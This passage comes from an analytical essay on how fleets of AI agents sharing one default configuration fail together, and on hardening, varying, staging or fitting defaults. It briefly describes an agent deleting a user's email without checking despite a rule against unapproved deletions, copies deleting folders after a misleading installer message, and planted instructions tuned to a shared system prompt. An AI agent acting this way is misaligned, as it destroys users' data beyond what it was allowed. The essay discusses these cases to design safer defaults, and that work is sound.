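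Sharing weights had a smaller effect than a reader might infer from the odds ratios. Two copies of Mistral Small both failed a share of tasks about 21.6 percentage points higher than if their failures had been independent. With Gemma 3 as the second agent, the excess was about 19.1 points, so changing the weights removed only about an eighth of it. Changing the weights made a larger difference with three separate agents, where one agent's mistake could not spoil another's work. Among tasks that at least one of the two compared agents failed, the share both failed fell from 83% to 64% when the second agent switched to the other vendor's model.

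Much of what remains may be due to the tasks, since hard ones are hard for every model. Some may come from the instructions and settings that both agents still shared. The models also differed in ability, which distorts some of the comparisons. Bhardwaj and colleagues chose to lead with the odds ratio after seeing the results, though the measure they had registered still showed less joint failure with the different vendor's model. They tested no frontier models, and they always gave both agents in a pair the same task, while copies in a real fleet often receive different ones.

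They did not run the counterpart experiment, which would give two copies of Mistral Small the same tasks but different system prompts and tools. That would show how much of the remaining overlap a vendor could remove by varying its defaults, without deployers having to change models.

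## Designing defaults so that copies do not all fail together

A vendor can make simultaneous failures rarer by making the shared default safer or by making the copies differ. A safer default lowers p, the chance that any one copy fails. Varying the copies lowers r, the correlation between their failures, but often leaves p unchanged. A vendor with a fixed budget has to trade these off, because every extra variant needs testing.

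### What hardening and variety achieve

Suppose 8,000 copies share a default that has a 1% chance of containing a destructive flaw, and that such a flaw would eventually make every copy fail. The expected loss is 80 copies, but the actual loss will be either none or all 8,000.

| Design | Expected loss | Chance of some loss | Chance of losing all 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One default, 1% chance of a flaw | 80 | 1% | 1% |
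| One hardened default, 0.5% chance | 40 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Four variants of 2,000 copies, 1% each, independent | 80 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| Four hardened variants, 0.5% each, independent | 40 | 2.0% | 1 in 1.6 billion |

Halving the chance of a flaw halves the expected loss, but the worst case is still losing all 8,000 copies. Splitting the fleet evenly across four independent variants, each with the original 1% chance of a flaw, keeps the expected loss at 80 copies. The chance of losing any copies rises about fourfold, to 1 − 0.99⁴, but a flaw now usually affects 2,000 copies. The whole fleet fails only if all four variants are flawed.

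If only the total number of lost copies matters, variety achieves nothing here and hardening is better. Variety helps when losing 8,000 copies at once is worse than losing 2,000 on four separate occasions, which is often true. Suppose the vendor's support staff can restore 500 copies a day. Restoring 8,000 copies takes them 16 days, with an average wait of eight days per deployer, while restoring 2,000 takes four days, with an average wait of two. Variety therefore cuts the expected wait by about three quarters, although the same number of copies fail on average.

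### When the flaw is in the shared weights

The calculation assumes that the variants share no flaws. In practice, a vendor would probably vary the prompt, tools or permissions and keep the same model. In the next table, each copy's total risk is still 1%, but part of it comes from the model's weights, which all four variants share. The expected loss is 80 in every row.

| Share of the risk that lies in the weights | Chance of some loss | Chance of losing all 8,000 |
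|---|---|---|
| None | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million |
| A tenth | 3.7% | 0.1% |
| Half | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Nine tenths | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| All | 1% | 1% |

If a tenth of the risk comes from the model weights, varying the defaults makes a total loss a tenth as likely as it is with a single default, but still 100,000 times more likely than with fully independent variants. If half the risk comes from the weights, varying the defaults only halves the chance of a total loss. Hardening a single default to a 0.5% failure rate would also halve that chance, and would halve the expected loss as well.

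Nobody seems to have measured where a real product falls in this table, but the related evidence is not encouraging. When Bhardwaj and colleagues gave the second agent in a pair a different vendor's model, about seven eighths of the excess joint failure remained. In SNARE, a few scenarios made almost every product and model fail. Some of that overlap probably comes from the task itself, which a vendor cannot vary.

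### Programs written separately that failed together

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write a program to the same specification, the versions run side by side, and a majority vote decides the output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment, and all 27 then ran on a million more.

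The programs were very good individually. Six never failed, and 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases. But more than one program failed in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if the failures had been independent. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. Four programmers, for instance, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. In Knight and Leveson's preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities, so separate teaching had not prevented these faults.

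The experiment covered one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Advocates of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson complained in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some critics had misdescribed their work. They concluded that the method might still help, but less than the theory predicts.

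Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five harnesses, 23 models and three programming languages in 69 combinations, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. Across a million cases, more than one program failed in 429, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Each model ran in only one harness, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the model from that of the harness.

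Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 never failed. If the programs had failed independently, the average for a group would have been below one.

The number of groups that failed, 5,452, is exactly what would result if 18 of the 48 programs shared one fault and two others shared another. Other patterns could give similar totals, but this one also fits the averages. If it is right, more than a third of the programs failed on the same 420 or so inputs, even though they came from different combinations of model, harness and language.

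A fleet would benefit less than Ron and colleagues' figures imply, because their improvement comes from voting, and a deployer who runs one agent has no others to outvote it. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that producing N versions used to cost about N times as much as producing one, and that language models have made this much cheaper. Running three agents on every task would still roughly triple the running cost, and the agents would have to vote on a command, such as deleting a folder, before any of them ran it.

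The two studies differ on why the programs failed together. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the common faults came from ambiguity in the specification, while Ron and colleagues trace many of those they found to hard or ambiguous passages in the same specification. If Ron and colleagues are right, clearer instructions would reduce joint failures across all versions, without needing the versions to differ.

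Knight and Leveson also point out that hardware designers look for ways of failing that their designs share and alter the designs to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make the designs fail differently. A vendor could do the same by recording which scenarios each configuration fails and choosing the variants whose failures overlap least, since prompts that differ only in wording might still fail on the same scenarios.

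### A safer shared default

Many current defaults could be made more secure. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (Li, Li and Li, 2026), a position paper without experiments, calls OpenClaw and similar agents "insecure by default" and warns of permissive settings that grant too much access to files and tools. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) cites tests in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of only 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios.

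They also describe a failure with no attacker. A user asks OpenClaw to organise and archive old email, and the agent decides that many messages have expired and deletes them without checking. The rule against unapproved deletions in OpenClaw's default AGENTS.md works only if the model follows it, so defaults that the harness or operating system enforces are more reliable.

A narrow default scope, such as one project folder and no accounts or credentials until a task needs them, limits the damage an agent can do. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes such a default on a web platform where scientists use coding agents to run large computations on shared machines. Each agent runs under its user's identity and has no privileges that the user lacks. It can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without a prompt, but a write anywhere else in the user's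 home folder always needs approval, because the agent could otherwise change its own permission settings.

A sandbox that is on by default limits the agent however a command is written, but it doesn't stop the agent from deleting a data folder inside the project.

Requiring confirmation for irreversible actions guards against the deletion only if the person reads the prompt. It is better to make the action reversible. If the harness moves deleted folders to a recoverable trash folder for 30 days, all 8,000 copies might still follow the misleading message on the same morning, but the harm would be far smaller because every deployer could restore their data. Some actions, such as sending an email or changing a live database, cannot be undone this way and should still require confirmation.

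Permissions that expire reduce the number of agents with broad access at any one time. Suppose that on any working day 1% of developers without a broad allow rule, such as one for any Python command, add one to get through an unusual task. If the rules never lapse, about 92% of developers will have one after 250 working days. If they lapse after five working days, about 5% will have one at any time, and far fewer copies will be able to act on a misleading message unchecked. But a developer who uses Python every day would have to approve the rule again each week, so expiry suits occasional permissions much better than routine ones. Credentials can work similarly. Thareja and colleagues' platform issues a new credential for submitting jobs every time a user starts a session.

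These settings have their own drawbacks, and a bug in the sandbox would also affect every copy. Thareja and colleagues evaluated their platform through case studies, which show that the controls work as designed but do not measure how much harm they prevent.

### Secure defaults in European law

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, makes part of this a legal duty. Manufacturers must supply hardware and software products sold in the EU with a "secure by default configuration" and a way to reset them to their original state, unless they agree otherwise with a business customer for a tailor-made product. The Act as adopted applies this duty from 11 December 2027.

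An agent sold for installation on a customer's machine would presumably count as such a product. Most of the Act does not apply to free and open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which could exempt some self-hosted agents. The Act has no list of secure settings, so each manufacturer works them out from its own assessment of cybersecurity risks. It is therefore unclear whether the duty covers an agent that deletes the wrong folder when no attacker is involved.

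The Act also requires manufacturers, where applicable, to install security updates automatically by default, with an easy way to opt out and an option to postpone. This helps close security holes quickly, but it also keeps copies on the same version, and a faulty update can reach most of a fleet before anybody notices.

### Releasing a new default in stages

An update from CrowdStrike, an American security company, did exactly that on 19 July 2024. It crashed millions of Windows computers around the world, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how it happened:

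1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a new version of its sensor, the program that watches for attacks on each customer's machine. The version included a new type of detection rule with 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values.
2. In tests, and in the first few rules that CrowdStrike sent out, the 21st field contained a wildcard that matched anything. The sensor never had to read the missing value, so nothing went wrong.
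3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, one of which required a specific match in the 21st field. Sensors that received it tried to read a value that didn't exist, and the machines crashed.

According to CrowdStrike (2024), the company had been releasing new sensor code in stages, starting with its own machines. The rules were configuration data, not code, and TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage* reports that they had not gone through the same tests and reviews. Ten days after the crash, about 99% of the Windows sensors were back online.

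CrowdStrike now sends each new rule to a small test group, then to successively larger groups, which it calls rings. After each step it waits and collects data on how the machines are running, then either moves on or rolls the rule back. Customers can also choose when and where they receive updates.

Agent vendors also separate code from configuration in this way. A one-line edit to a system prompt can look too small to need a staged release, and xAI's edits to Grok took effect everywhere within minutes or hours. Anthropic, by contrast, released auto mode to one group of customers at a time over several months.

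Releasing a new default in stages can greatly reduce the expected loss. Suppose a default with the same 1% chance of a flaw goes to 80 copies, then to 800 in total, then to all 8,000. If the vendor has an 80% chance of noticing the flaw at the first stage and, if it is missed there, a 90% chance at the second, the expected loss is about 3.7 copies instead of 80, and the chance of losing all 8,000 is 0.02% instead of 1%. These detection rates are invented, but with them staging has a lower expected loss than either the hardened default or the four variants.

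The calculation holds only if a flaw appears during the rollout. CrowdStrike's missing value did no damage from February to July because no rule needed it. A permissive default could likewise pass through every ring without incident, then destroy folders everywhere when the misleading installer message appears. Staged release catches defaults that go wrong in ordinary use, but a vendor has to supply the trigger to catch those that need one, for instance by planting misleading error messages in a sandboxed copy before the first ring. CrowdStrike made the equivalent change to its tests, which now use a specific value in every field.

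Restoring the old default stops further deletions but doesn't recover the deleted folders, and a crashed copy may be unable to receive the correction. Releasing changes in stages also delays useful ones. CrowdStrike built its fast channel to respond quickly to new attacks, and in a staged release the machines updated last stay exposed longest. A vendor might therefore move faster when tightening a default than when loosening one, although a tighter default can also stall a fleet of agents.

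### Requiring a choice

A vendor can also ship no default and require each deployer to choose at setup. The best-known evidence comes from retirement saving. Carroll, Choi and colleagues, in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions* (2009), studied a large American financial company whose new employees had 30 days to return a form stating whether they wanted to join its savings plan. In November 1997 the company replaced the form with a telephone line, and after that employees who did nothing were not enrolled.

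Employees hired in the first seven months of 1997 had to choose, and 69% of them had enrolled after three months, compared with 41% of those hired in the same months of 1998. The gap shrank to 17 percentage points after two years and to five after three and a half, so the requirement mainly brought forward decisions people would have made later. At three months, the employees who had to choose were saving about as much as the others did after 30 months.

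The company made other changes at the same time, including to the number of investment funds and the dates on which people could join. Carroll and colleagues argue that most of these changes made the plan more attractive, so the effect of requiring a choice was probably larger than measured. They also note that the limited joining dates alone can't explain a gap that lasted for years.

Requiring a choice worked well at getting people to decide, but it did not make their choices more varied. Two employees picked at random had made the same choice about 57% of the time when 69% were enrolled, and about 52% of the time when 41% were. A required choice produces variety only if people want different things. If 90% of the deployers in a fleet of 8,000 pick auto-approval at setup, 7,200 copies share it, much as they would have under a default.

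Carroll and colleagues conclude that requiring people to choose is best when they tend to put decisions off and their needs differ widely, and that a default is better when people know less than whoever sets it. On this view, a vendor could reasonably ask deployers whether an agent may email people outside the company, since they know the answer. It should probably not ask them whether to allow `Bash(python:*)`, because many developers don't realise how much that rule permits.

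### Fitted and randomised defaults

A default can also depend on facts the harness can check at installation. If version control holds a recent copy of every file, the agent could delete files without asking. If the folder contains the only copy of something, or the agent can reach credentials for a live database, it could start in a stricter mode. Thareja and colleagues' platform similarly fits its approval policy to shared scientific computing by always requiring approval to submit a workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands.

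Fitting the default to each copy's situation lowers the risk where the stakes are highest and also adds some variety, but the harness can't observe everything that matters. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about savings defaults based on an employee's age or salary, and add that employers worry about the legal risk of treating people unequally. Every copy also runs the same check, so if the check wrongly reports that a kind of folder has a backup, all the copies with that kind of folder will make the same mistake.

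Random variation doesn't require knowing anything about the deployer. Operating systems have used it for years in address-space layout randomisation, which puts a program's code and data at unpredictable places in memory each time it starts. An attack that relies on one fixed address then usually fails. With 65,536 equally likely positions, it would succeed on the first try on about one machine in 65,536. On the others it would typically crash the program, so the bug can still cause many failures at once, but a crash is usually much less harmful than a break-in.

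For agents, the closest parallel to an attack that relies on a fixed memory address is a planted instruction tuned to the exact wording of a widely shared system prompt. Varying the prompt between copies might make that instruction work on fewer of them. It would not stop an instruction that relies on the model's general habits, just as randomizing addresses does not stop an attack that needs no fixed address.

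If thousands of network clients lose contact with a server and all retry at the same moment, they can overload it again, so programmers add a random delay to each retry. Agents' schedules could work the same way. Suppose 8,000 copies have a job set for 9 a.m. and the harness starts each one at a random moment in the following hour. About 133 would start each minute. If the vendor noticed a fault after six minutes and could stop the rest, about 800 copies would have run the faulty job instead of all 8,000. The drawback is that a user's job may start up to an hour late. The method works even if the flaw is in the shared weights, because it only requires copies to start at different times.

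### The costs of variety and of asking

The main objection to random variants is that some users get a worse one, which can also raise the total loss. Suppose 8,000 copies use a default with a 1% chance of a flaw. If the vendor instead splits them equally between that default and three weaker ones, with chances of 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%, the expected loss rises from 80 copies to 140. The chance of losing the whole fleet almost disappears, but the average deployer's risk is 75% higher. A vendor can reply that it should randomise only between settings that its tests can't tell apart, so that it never knowingly gives anyone a worse one, and move everyone off the worse variant as soon as a difference appears. That is a good reply for schedules and prompt wording but a poor one for permission modes, where the vendor usually knows which option is riskier.

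Varied defaults also cost more to test and support. If a flaw shows up in one test run in 1,000, a vendor that does 4,000 runs on a single default has a 2% chance of missing it. If the vendor splits those runs equally between four variants, the chance of missing such a flaw in any given variant is 37%. Unless the testing budget grows, the increase in p could easily outweigh the benefit of variety. Support staff would also have to work out which variant a user has. Thareja and colleagues regarded differences between copies as a defect. In their earlier set-up, each user kept separate instruction files for each agent, the copies drifted apart, and the quality of the help depended on who had written the files. They replaced these with one centrally maintained set.

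There are two partial replies. If the variants differ in only one or two settings, most tests apply to all of them. Known, random differences also make faults easier to trace. Anthropic needed weeks to distinguish problems caused by three overlapping changes to Claude Code from ordinary complaints. If it had given each change to a random half of users, comparing the two halves would have pointed to the cause much sooner.

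Another objection to safer defaults that interrupt people is that people switch them off. Anthropic's figures on allow rules support this, and a strict default protects very few deployers if most of them replace it with the same permissive rule. Vendors can address this by prompting rarely and only for actions that nobody can undo. In Thareja and colleagues' platform, the general off switch does not disable the prompt for submitting workflows, which is easier to accept for one occasional action than for every command. Vendors can also limit other questions, as this platform does with requests for feedback, so that users don't learn to dismiss them.

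Required choices can fail in the same way, because people click through them. In Carroll and colleagues' study, only about 5% of employees failed to return the form, but it came with other forms that the law required, and the personnel department sent reminders. The employees' savings rates didn't look more haphazard than those of people who had chosen in their own time.

Yan's experiment with agents is less reassuring. Of the 35 people who had to set four permission rules, 31 chose "ask" for at least three, and 16 chose it for all four. Although everyone had to choose, nearly half ended up with identical rules that postponed every decision, and the group later approved most of the overreaching requests.

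A vendor could remove "ask" from the options, so that the deployer has to choose "allow" or "never" for a concrete example, such as deleting a file that has no other copy. Yan's results suggest that this might help, because the "never" rules blocked 31 overreaching actions without any prompt, while the "allow" rules let 15 through. But only 26 of the 140 rules were of either kind, and people who had to pick between the two might choose differently. If most of them picked "allow" to get through the setup screen, the required choice would recreate a permissive default, and the vendor could say that every deployer had agreed to it.
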